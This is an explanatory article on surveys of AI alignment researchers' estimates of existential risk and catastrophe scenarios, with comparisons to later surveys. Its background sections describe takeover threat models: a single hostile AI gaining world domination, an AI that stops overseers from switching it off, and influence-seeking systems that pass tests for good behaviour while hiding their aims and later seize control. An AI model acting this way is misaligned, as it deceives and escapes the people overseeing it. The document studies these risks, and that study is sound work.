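# Surveys of AI alignment researchers on existential risk and catastrophe scenarios, 2020–2021

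## The surveys and the views they bear on

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Much of the concern behind it is about existential catastrophe, an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. In 2020 and 2021, several people in the field asked its researchers, and the users of an online forum where many of them write, how likely AI was to cause such an event, what form it would take and how fast AI would advance beforehand. The answers also bear on critics' charge that later researchers simply deferred to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Much of the field's early thinking came from MIRI and Yudkowsky, who expected AI to pass very suddenly from human level to far beyond it.

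Two of the four exercises went to selected researchers. In August 2020 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 people in AI safety and governance. In June 2021 they published an abbreviated version of the results as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of five kinds of catastrophe, with a catch-all option for anything else. At the time, critics had attacked the scenarios first used to make the field's case, the newer alternatives existed mostly as blog posts, and it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found most plausible.

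Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran a shorter survey from 3 to 26 May 2021 and reported it in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. He had been arguing on a forum against an analysis that gave one class of AI risk scenarios a low probability, and he wanted to know what people in the field thought.

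The other two took place in public on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. In a September 2020 thread, users posted probability distributions over the date of an existential catastrophe from any cause, not just AI. That November, readers answered a poll called "AGI Predictions" by clicking on a scale beneath each question. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the poll's organisers defined as a single system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

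| Exercise | Recipients | Respondents | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, scenario survey, August 2020 | 135 researchers | 75 | Which kind of AI catastrophe is most likely, given that one happens |
| LessWrong forecasting thread, September 2020 | Open to all users | 8 forecasts by 26 September | When an existential catastrophe from any cause will happen, if ever |
| LessWrong "AGI Predictions" poll, November 2020 | Open to all users | Whoever chose to click, question by question | Catastrophe from AGI, speed of takeoff, a single winner, the route to AGI |
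| Bensinger, two-question survey, May 2021 | About 117 people working on long-term AI risk | 44 | How likely a drastic loss of future value is, from two causes |

The response rates were 56% for the scenario survey and about 38% for Bensinger's. His count of 117 people invited is approximate, because he sent most of the invitations through a contact at each organisation and relied on the contacts' counts. The LessWrong exercises have no response rate, since nobody drew up a list of people to ask.

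### Who was in the field by 2020

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace the institutional history to 2000, when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, to build safe advanced AI. The institute later turned from hastening such systems to studying their dangers, and it took its present name in 2012. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which studied advanced AI among several threats to humanity.

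From 2012 onwards, deep learning, the training of large neural networks on many examples, changed both AI and the study of its risks. By 2020 OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the companies building the most capable systems, had safety teams. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, studied AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded research on the subject and employed its own researchers. Smaller groups such as AI Impacts, which collects evidence relevant to forecasting AI, also worked on it, as did independent researchers who published on the AI Alignment Forum.

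Bensinger sent his survey to MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. Of the roughly 117 recipients, 17 worked at MIRI. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett contacted a broader group, with more people in governance. They name twelve organisations as examples, including MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy but not OpenAI or DeepMind.

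### MIRI's picture of a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky built on an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

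In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated this idea with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson took the gradualist side. The two debated the same themes live in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley's wiki entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and MIRI published the posts as a book under that title (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is the community's word for the sudden ascent.

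In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity at the point where an AI understands how to do AI theory in the way that human researchers try to do it. The ability to rewrite its own source code would not be enough, because the AI would also have to take over the thinking that had produced the code. From then on the AI would be doing research on itself, and each gain in ability would make it better at finding the next. People have long used tools to make better tools, but in a post on Overcoming Bias Yudkowsky rejected the suggestion that humanity was therefore already going through such a process. On his account, this feedback loop did not exist in the past.

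How sudden the ascent is depends on how much each gain yields. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. He proposed that each party to the debate write down its return-on-investment curve and state which curves it thought the historical record had falsified. Suppose, for example, that each improvement makes possible a further improvement *r* times as large. If *r* is one half, a first gain of 1 leads to gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the total never passes 2. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains do not shrink, and the total keeps growing as long as the return holds up. The fast-takeoff view holds that returns stay high from roughly human ability to far beyond it. MIRI's announcement of the report, *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013), described this question as one of the open problems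 in the institute's research program.

The ascent in this picture is local as well as fast. It happens inside one system or project and does not spread across the economy as it goes. *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong wiki article, gives the usual definition of a "hard" takeoff as an abrupt, local increase in capability over minutes, days or months. A later essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the typical story, in which a small team with little computing power builds an unimpressive system that improves itself to far beyond human ability within days or weeks, in a world generally much like today's.

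The future then depends on that one system's goals. Burden and colleagues report that Yudkowsky, in his early writing for the institute, thought the first self-improving AI to surpass humans would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He believed then that people could make such an AI "Friendly", or reliably benevolent, but he saw a danger that they would build one without knowing how to make it so.

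### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide audience and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' summary, he classed a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

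The length of an AI takeoff matters because it affects whether one project could gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. If a project goes from ordinary to overwhelming in a few days, rivals have no time to catch up and governments have no time to intervene. Over several years, others could copy its methods or at least see what was coming.

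Bostrom then explained why an AI with such a lead might use it against people even if it bore them no malice. He argued that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal (the orthogonality thesis), so greater intelligence would not by itself bring kinder aims. He also argued that AIs with very different goals would still tend to take the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and preventing anyone from switching them off (instrumental convergence). His well-known example is a superintelligence given the trivial task of making paperclips. It has reason to convert the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory, and to stop any overseer from interfering, since that would mean fewer paperclips.

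Carlier, Clarke and Schuett gave their respondents a short version of this story, labelled "Superintelligence". In their version, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of complete world domination, and the future then contains very little of what people value. They later decided the label was a mistake, because Bostrom describes many scenarios in his book of that name. "Single-AI takeover scenario" is more exact.

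### Christiano's alternative

The main rival view among alignment researchers came from Paul Christiano, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI. His essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) replaced vague talk of fast and slow takeoffs with a definition that could be checked against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

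At growth of 3% a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a "slow" takeoff by this test would therefore be an unprecedented economic upheaval. It counts as slow because several years of extraordinary growth come before the one-year doubling and give the world some notice. In a fast takeoff, growth stays below the four-year doubling rate until output doubles within a year.

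Christiano argued that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact as a good one. The worse versions should therefore arrive first and transform the economy before the powerful systems exist. He thought his disagreement with fast-takeoff proponents was mostly about this earlier period, because they believed that something makes weak AI systems radically less useful than strong ones. He expected AGI to arrive in a world where everything is already in turmoil, while they expected a world that still looks much as it did in 2018, except that one party is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

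The word "slow" has caused confusion ever since. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that Christiano's term means smooth or continuous, and that a smooth takeoff may well end sooner in calendar time than an abrupt one. Bostrom also used the term differently, for a takeoff lasting decades or more. A researcher who rejected a takeoff of days could thus still expect one that Bostrom would have called moderate. Christiano himself gave an abrupt takeoff a probability of about one third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky's live commentary on Christiano's essay, part of an exchange between the two, dates from September 2021, so no respondent had read it when answering any of the four exercises.

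If AI progress is gradual, a catastrophe would have to come from something other than one system's sudden leap. Christiano (2019) described two such possibilities in *What failure looks like*, and the scenario survey included both as options.

The first part of the post describes the easy-to-measure-goals scenario. Machine learning works by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well, so it helps most where there is a score. It is easier to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Christiano argued that as AI takes over more of the economy and government, measurable stand-ins win out over what people actually want. In this scenario, corporations pursue profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and police forces create a false sense of security. People notice and patch the measures for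 a while, until the system grows too complex for human reasoning to correct. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and many people will be getting richer. Humans end up as one weak influence among many on where society goes.

The second part, the influence-seeking scenario, starts with training, which favours AI systems that perform well. A system that wants influence for itself will perform well because that is how it gains influence. Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default, though he did not claim to know how often it would. People have trouble finding these systems, since any test for good behaviour rewards an influence-seeker for passing it. The systems make themselves useful and look harmless for as long as that serves their aims. Society comes to depend on them so heavily that it could not recover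 if many failed together. Then some shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, sets off a cascade of failures in which the systems gain more by no longer cooperating, and humans lose control permanently. This catastrophe involves many AIs already at work throughout the economy, unlike the single-AI takeover.

Christiano saw no clear line between the two routes, and he said a fast enough takeoff would bring his expectations closer to the stereotype of one AI taking its makers by surprise. The same problems would then occur inside one laboratory instead of across the world. The scenario survey's other options were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI developments had enabled or worsened.

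### Reading the numbers

Suppose five researchers estimate the probability that a single AI took over, given that AI caused an existential catastrophe. Their estimates are 1%, 5%, 15%, 35% and 69%.

The median is the middle answer, 15%. The mean is the sum divided by five, or 25%. The mean is higher because one high answer pulls it up. If the last researcher had said 99%, the mean would have been 31% and the median still 15%. The interquartile range is the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list, here 5% and 35%, or 30 percentage points. It measures the spread of the middle half of the group and ignores the extremes. The mean absolute deviation, another measure of spread, is the average distance of the answers from the mean, here about 22 points.

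All five answers are conditional probabilities, given that an AI catastrophe of some kind has happened. A researcher's overall probability of a single-AI takeover is therefore their answer multiplied by their probability of any AI catastrophe. If the person who answered 35% thinks a catastrophe is 10% likely, the overall figure is 3.5%, and if they think it is 60% likely, the figure is 21%. Two researchers can give the same answers to the scenario survey and still differ sixfold on how likely the scenario is. Any estimate of the overall danger has to come from Bensinger's survey and the LessWrong exercises.

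## How likely researchers thought an AI catastrophe was

On average, Bensinger's respondents put the chance of a drastic loss of future value at about 30% from too little safety research and about 40% from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. The wording of the questions and the selection of respondents both affected these numbers.

### Recipients and questions

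Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, most of whom Beth Barnes of OpenAI had suggested. At the five organisations other than MIRI, he asked a contact to pass it to everyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of past work on them. FHI's contact sent it widely and thought that five to eight of the recipients might not fit the description. Barnes posted it in an OpenAI chat channel with 85 members, told people to reply only if they fitted the description, and guessed how many did. CHAI's contact gave Bensinger a count from memory.

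He originally planned to survey only technical safety researchers, and to ask them only about safety research. Rohin Shah, who commented on a draft, suggested adding Open Philanthropy and people who work on strategy and forecasting. Carl Shulman, another commenter, proposed a question like the one on deployers' intentions.

Both questions were about a future of "drastically less" value, and they differed in the cause:

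- The *safety-research question* named humanity's failure to do enough technical AI safety research, meaning good research on how to get highly capable AI to produce reliably beneficial long-term outcomes.
- The *intent question* named AI systems not doing, or not optimising, what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

A note explained that respondents should interpret "enough" research by comparing our future with that of an otherwise similar world that put a huge effort into technical safety. Bensinger's example was ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, who work together on the problem for 200 subjective years well before AGI arrives. He did not want a comparison with a world that had somehow received a perfect AI program. He expected some people to give a lower answer to the safety-research question than to the intent question, because they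 thought AI might still go wrong after an effort on that scale.

Outcomes in which the future has "drastically less" value than it could have had include more than extinction. The future would also lose most of its value if AI systems kept everyone alive and comfortable, but humans permanently lost their say over what happens and civilisation never became more than a small part of what it might have been. One respondent, who gave 0.2 to both questions, found "drastically less" confusing because it could describe either a future far better than the present that might have been better still, or one in which we destroy the world. The respondent tried to give a number between the two and would have given a lower one for destruction alone.

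The phrase also sets no threshold. One reader asked whether a future 99.9% as good as possible would count as drastically worse, given how much 0.1% of an astronomically large future is worth. Bensinger replied that he meant a large relative loss, and that the survey's title, "Existential risk from AI", should have made this clear. But he would count the loss of 10% of all the galaxies humanity could reach as an existential catastrophe, while the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for cases where very little of humanity's potential remains. Bensinger said he would probably use a number if he ran the survey again. He also thought the threshold made little practical difference if AI catastrophes nearly always destroy 98% or more of the future's value.

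### What respondents answered

The mean answer to the safety-research question was about 0.3 and the median was 0.2. For the intent question, the mean was about 0.4 and the median was 0.3. Among the answers that Bensinger published with comments, the lowest pair was 0.019 and 0.02 and the highest was 0.98 and 0.96. The respondent who gave the lowest pair put the chance that humans achieve AGI at about 0.94, so the low answers did not come from doubt that AGI was possible. One person gave ranges of 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.9.

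Many respondents wrote that their probabilities were unstable, or that they might give different ones after more thought. Several explained how their answer depended on their interpretation of a phrase, and four quantified the difference.

| Answers given (safety research, intent) | Alternative reading | Answer on that reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5 | Ignore futures that fall short only because nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI | Intent: about 0.15 |
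| 0.48, 0.56 | Take "what deployers intended" literally, so that an AI which thwarts bad intentions may do good | Intent: 0.38 |
| 0.98, 0.96 | Do not call a catastrophe "unintended" if the deployers did not care what happened | Intent: 0.85 |
| 0.15, 0.3 | Let the ten thousand researchers build the first AGI themselves, instead of handing over a blueprint that others may ignore | Safety research: about 0.3 |

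The first of these respondents went from even odds to roughly one in seven without changing any belief about AI. Others described similar choices but did not estimate their effect. One counted worlds in which human preferences are so incoherent that an AI could only shape them into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. Another asked whether "intended" meant what deployers want now or what they would want after reflection.

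However, wording cannot explain the whole spread. The respondent at 0.96 would still have said 0.85 on the more restrictive reading, 83 percentage points above the respondent at 0.02. The comments also overrepresent people who gave high probabilities, a pattern Bensinger noticed but could not explain.

Of the nineteen respondents whose comments appear in the results, twelve gave a higher number for the intent question than for the safety-research question. A higher number for the safety-research question may seem odd, since better research looks like an imperfect remedy for AI that goes against its deployers' wishes. One of the twelve gave 0.2 for the safety-research question and 0.9 for the intent question, because they thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another, who gave 0.26 and 0.66, thought that developers might ignore a solution, that those who used it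 might lose out to competitors, or that no solution might exist.

But five of the nineteen thought a catastrophe from too little safety research was more likely than one from AI not doing what people intended, and two gave equal answers. The five answers are consistent because safety research might also prevent other kinds of harm. The respondent who gave 0.1 and 0.05 thought a massive research effort might also repair failures of human coordination, including the kind that lead to nuclear war. Another, who gave 0.73 and 0.7, had in mind dangers from AI other than misalignment that have technical solutions. The respondent who gave 0.98 and 0.96 allowed for a remote case in which people deliberately use AI to salvage a small part of the future's value. The AI would then have done what they intended, but nearly all of that value would still have been lost for lack of research.

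A reader of *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* suspected a more basic misreading behind the highest numbers: some people may have given the probability of disaster on the assumption that research was insufficient or AI misaligned. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is 20% likely, and that it would ruin the future in nine cases out of ten, should answer 0.18, but would answer 0.9 to the conditional question. Someone who knew the field replied that at least one person working on long-term AI risk did hold probabilities that high, and expected that the others had meant theirs too. Nobody could tell from the data which explanation was right, though the comment from the respondent who answered 0.98 reads like a considered view.

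### Who answered and who did not

About 73 recipients did not answer, and their views could change the average considerably. If they would have averaged 10% on the intent question, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 21% instead of 40%. If they would have averaged 60%, it would be about 52%. Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they responded. Counting only responses that named an employer, he found response rates of 28% to 30% among people who received the survey early, midway and late in its run, so short notice probably wasn't why people didn't respond.

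Respondents may also have been influenced by knowing that Bensinger, a MIRI employee, thought the risk high. He had argued on the forum against an analysis that put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, which he considered far too confident that things would go well. He acknowledged that respondents who followed the argument might have anchored on it or shifted their answers towards his.

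He also checked whether MIRI staff were more likely than others to reply. They made up 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer (5 of 27), an excess of about one person. MIRI staff averaged 80% on the intent question, against about 28% for everyone else who named an employer, but reducing MIRI's share to 15% would lower the average of the 27 by only about two points.

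The check cannot cover the 17 respondents who named no employer. Their mean on the intent question was about 45%, well above that of respondents who named an employer other than MIRI. If the 17 were a mixture of MIRI staff and others, all answering like colleagues who named their employer, five or six would have to come from MIRI. MIRI staff would then be nearly a quarter of all respondents. Another possible explanation is that people with alarming estimates preferred not to name their employer. No respondent named DeepMind, so either nobody there replied or those who did are among the 17.

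Even without MIRI and the unidentified group, the 22 respondents from OpenAI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy gave a mean of 28% and a median of 26% on the intent question. Many respondents outside MIRI therefore believed that AI posed a serious risk to humanity's future, though the average for the whole field may have been different.

### What readers expected

On 28 May 2021, four days before he released the results, Bensinger published only the survey's method in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* and invited readers to forecast the answers. Most guessed too low. Eli Lifland came closest, with means of 23% and 33% for the two questions. William Kiely expected 18% and 45%, and Ben Pace 15% and 17%. One reader guessed too high, predicting 69% for the safety-research question. Sam Clarke, who had helped run the scenario survey the year before, expected a median of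 5% on both questions, but the actual medians were 20% and 30%.

Michael Aird, who kept a database of published estimates of existential risk, assumed in his forecast that MIRI staff would average 40% on the safety-research question, that everyone else would average about 7%, and that MIRI would supply a quarter of the respondents. His final forecast was a mean of 14% and a median of 6%. He was right that MIRI staff would give much higher estimates than everyone else, but he underestimated the other respondents. Those who named another employer averaged about 19%, with a median of 10%.

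Another reader guessed a mean for each organisation. The table shows these guesses beside the results, except the guess for MIRI, which was 60% on the intent question.

| Organisation | Intent question: guess | Intent question: result | Safety-research question: guess | Safety-research question: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15% | about 21% | 11% | about 13% |
| FHI | 11% | about 27% | 7% | about 19% |
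| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 18% | 39% | 15% | 39% |
| Open Philanthropy | 8% | about 35% | 6% | about 16% |

Each of these means comes from a handful of people, so one high answer could shift it by several points. Still, the reader's guesses were all too low, and Open Philanthropy's result on the intent question was more than four times the guess. The reader attributed the low guesses to their own optimism about the risk.

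Aird was surprised for a different reason. The survey's results ranked about fourth highest of some fifteen estimates in his database, although most of the others came from people at the same organisations. One commenter suggested that people hold back high numbers in public for fear of seeming strange. He had felt uneasy giving 65% in the anonymous scenario survey to things he expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. Bensinger added that someone who gives a low but worrying number sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who gives a high one sounds like a prophet of doom. Aird answered that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures, which public caution could not explain. He thought something about this survey had drawn in pessimists or encouraged pessimistic answers.

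### The scenario survey's unpublished figure

The most useful comparison was Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey, one of the anonymous surveys Aird mentioned. They asked respondents for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, but left the answers out of their abbreviated report. One of the people who ran the survey gave them in a comment on Bensinger's results. The median was 10% and the mean 23%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. When respondents considered a world in which people aligned with effective altruism, longtermism or the rationality community put no further money or work into AI safety and governance, the median rose to 25% and the mean to 32%.

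The median was a third of Bensinger's median on the intent question, even though this survey's question was broader and should have produced higher estimates. The broader question included misuse of AI by people, war made worse by AI, and any suboptimal use of AI that left humanity permanently far short of its potential.

The two surveys reached different people, and only one of the 43 scenario-survey respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. Bensinger asked respondents to fill in a number, while the scenario survey offered a list that began at 0.0001%, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a list makes low answers look normal. It is unclear which difference mattered most, but MIRI respondents cannot fully explain the gap between the surveys' estimates, since the median answer among Bensinger's respondents identified as non-MIRI was also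 well above 10%.

### Eight forecasts on LessWrong

In the September 2020 thread on existential catastrophe from any cause, staff of Ought, the organisation behind the forecasting tool Elicit, asked people to divide their probability among the years to 2120 and "later or never". The average of the first eight forecasts gave a 19.3% chance of catastrophe before 2120, with 2040 as the most likely year.

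Several participants explained how they arrived at their curves. One took a forecast of when AGI would arrive, multiplied it by 50% for the chance that it goes badly, and added a small background risk for nuclear war, engineered diseases and everything else. With this method, someone who thinks AGI is 60% likely by some date would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 30%. The participant said that more thought might raise the 50% to 90% or lower it to 10%, which would change the 30% in this example to anything from 6% to 54%.

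Another started from Ord's published estimate of one in six for the next century and adjusted it down slightly. A third based his forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users had put the chance that AI would kill more than 95% of people by 2100 at about 7%, and assumed 6% for outright extinction from AI. A fourth gave 25.6% for the century, including 8% in the 2030s and 11% in the 2040s, and attributed almost all of it to hostile superintelligence.

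In this thread, Aird also questioned a participant who had put the chance of AI turning out badly at roughly 50%, after averaging what seemed to be a wide range of informed opinion. Aird replied that the MIRI estimates he knew of were around 40 to 50% and that researchers such as Christiano gave something nearer 10%, so the average should be about 30%. The participant conceded that 40% might have been better. Aird warned that most people who estimate existential risk already think it is large, so their estimates are probably higher than those of equally well-informed outsiders.

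The thread's average of 19.3% is close to Bensinger's median of 20% on the safety-research question, but the thread's figure covers catastrophe from any cause by 2120, while Bensinger's survey covered two causes and set no deadline. The average also comes from eight people who chose to take part, so it is weak evidence of what LessWrong users think, and weaker evidence of what alignment researchers think.

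### Later surveys of people working on existential risk

The closest later counterpart to the 2021 survey took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. Attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and all were between 5% and 95%.

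The averages are close to Bensinger's, although the two groups probably share few members and the questions differ. The 2026 question had a deadline, which would tend to lower estimates, but it did not restrict the cause, which would tend to raise them. One respondent attributed most of their extinction probability to side effects of technology, such as a nuclear war. Bensinger's question restricted the cause but had no deadline, and it counted any drastic loss of value. The phrase "permanent human disempowerment" is also ambiguous. One respondent did not count a future in which reflective human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as we know them are gone.

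Critics of the 2026 survey made an objection that applies equally to the earlier ones. One accused the organisers of inviting people partly because they already agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, sending them essays from that cluster, and then presenting the poll as the judgement of the field's leaders. The organisers accepted that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, but they doubted that the essays had changed many answers and thought that many attendees had replied before reading them. If so, the essays had less effect on the results, but the choice of whom to invite would still have affected them.

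### Later surveys of AI researchers at large

AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group than alignment researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024: people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. About half of them answered a question on the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 answers. The same paper reports how the audience of a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and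 their answers are evidently a poor guide to what AI researchers think.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median on the same general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. The doubling makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, and across three versions of the question 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so a slightly different sample could have had a lower median.

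The response rate in that round was 10%, and AI Impacts analyzed answers from 1,580 people after removing those it had invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which it drew its list.

The series has vocal critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links it to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as an existential threat, and reports the complaint that speculative scenarios distract from discrimination, lost privacy and harm to workers. That complaint is mostly about which topics deserve attention, not whether researchers hold the views they reported. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, answered questions about the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and argued that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its robustness.

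In surveys that asked about similar outcomes, safety specialists' median estimates were between 10% and 30%, while the medians for AI researchers in general were 5% and 10%.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario survey, August 2020 | AI safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, May 2021, safety-research question | Researchers on long-term AI risk | Drastic loss of value from too little safety research, at any time | 20% | 30% |
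| Bensinger, May 2021, intent question | The same people | Drastic loss of value because AI does not do what deployers intended, at any time | 30% | 40% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors in leading AI venues | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors in leading AI venues | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | 10% | 18.3% |
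| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Leaders in work on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The scenario survey and the AI Impacts surveys are the easiest to compare because they asked about AI as a whole and set no deadline, although the scenario survey asked about a broader outcome. The remaining gap between the groups may arise because safety specialists have spent longer on the arguments, because people who find the arguments convincing are more likely to become safety specialists, or both. The figures cannot separate these effects.

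### Surveys that measured something else

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked about extinction by 2100, a narrower outcome with a deadline. It brought together experts on various global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-run predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave extinction from all causes a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI, and superforecasters put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 0.4%. Participants argued for months, with payments for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

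The expert group was again self-selected. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The organisers found that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in how many?") than when asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect could change the conclusions completely. No survey in the table above asked for odds, so all of them may share this weakness.

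Some surveys do not ask for a probability. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reported that a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, and existential threat was not the main concern. A researcher could answer 10% to AI Impacts and still, without contradiction, worry more about harms that seem certain. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. People may hold that policy preference for many reasons.

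Newspaper polls show little more than the range of opinion. Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought it was low and some thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.

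"Catastrophe" can also mean an event far smaller than an existential one. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance, without further safeguards, of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, used a lower death threshold and asked about an AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Superforecasters were thus more worried than experts about an event of that size, although in 2022 they had been much less worried than experts about extinction.

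## Which catastrophe researchers expected

Respondents to Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's scenario survey did not agree on which kind of AI catastrophe was most likely. Conditional on an AI catastrophe, the median probabilities were nearly equal for the five named scenarios and highest for "other scenarios", but individual answers varied widely.

### The six options

The organisers picked the five scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reprints their descriptions, which came to this:

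- *Single-AI takeover* (labelled "Superintelligence"): one hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- *Influence-seeking*: many AIs trained by accident to seek influence fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- *Easy-to-measure goals*: AIs pursue what can be measured, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future. Cases that also involve single-AI takeover or influence-seeking do not count.
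- *War*: a war between humans, made worse by developments in AI, causes the catastrophe. People act deliberately, for example by using nuclear or AI-enabled weapons, but no catastrophe would have happened without the developments in AI.
- *Misuse*: one or more people or groups cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, outside a war of the kind just described.
- *Other scenarios*: anything else.

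In the single-AI, influence-seeking and easy-to-measure-goals scenarios, AI systems with the wrong goals gain power at humanity's expense. In the war and misuse scenarios, people do the damage and AI makes it possible. The blogger Scott Alexander gave examples of these two in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021). A country that gains a large military advantage from AI might attack before its rivals catch up, or its rivals might expect this and attack first. Terrorists might use AI to invent a biological weapon. A dictatorship might use AI to predict and crush dissent forever, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

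The organisers asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Respondents rated their confidence in their answers and reported whether their estimate of the single-AI scenario had changed since they entered the field.

### What respondents answered

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other", because a few respondents gave very high numbers. For every scenario, at least one respondent answered 70% or more.

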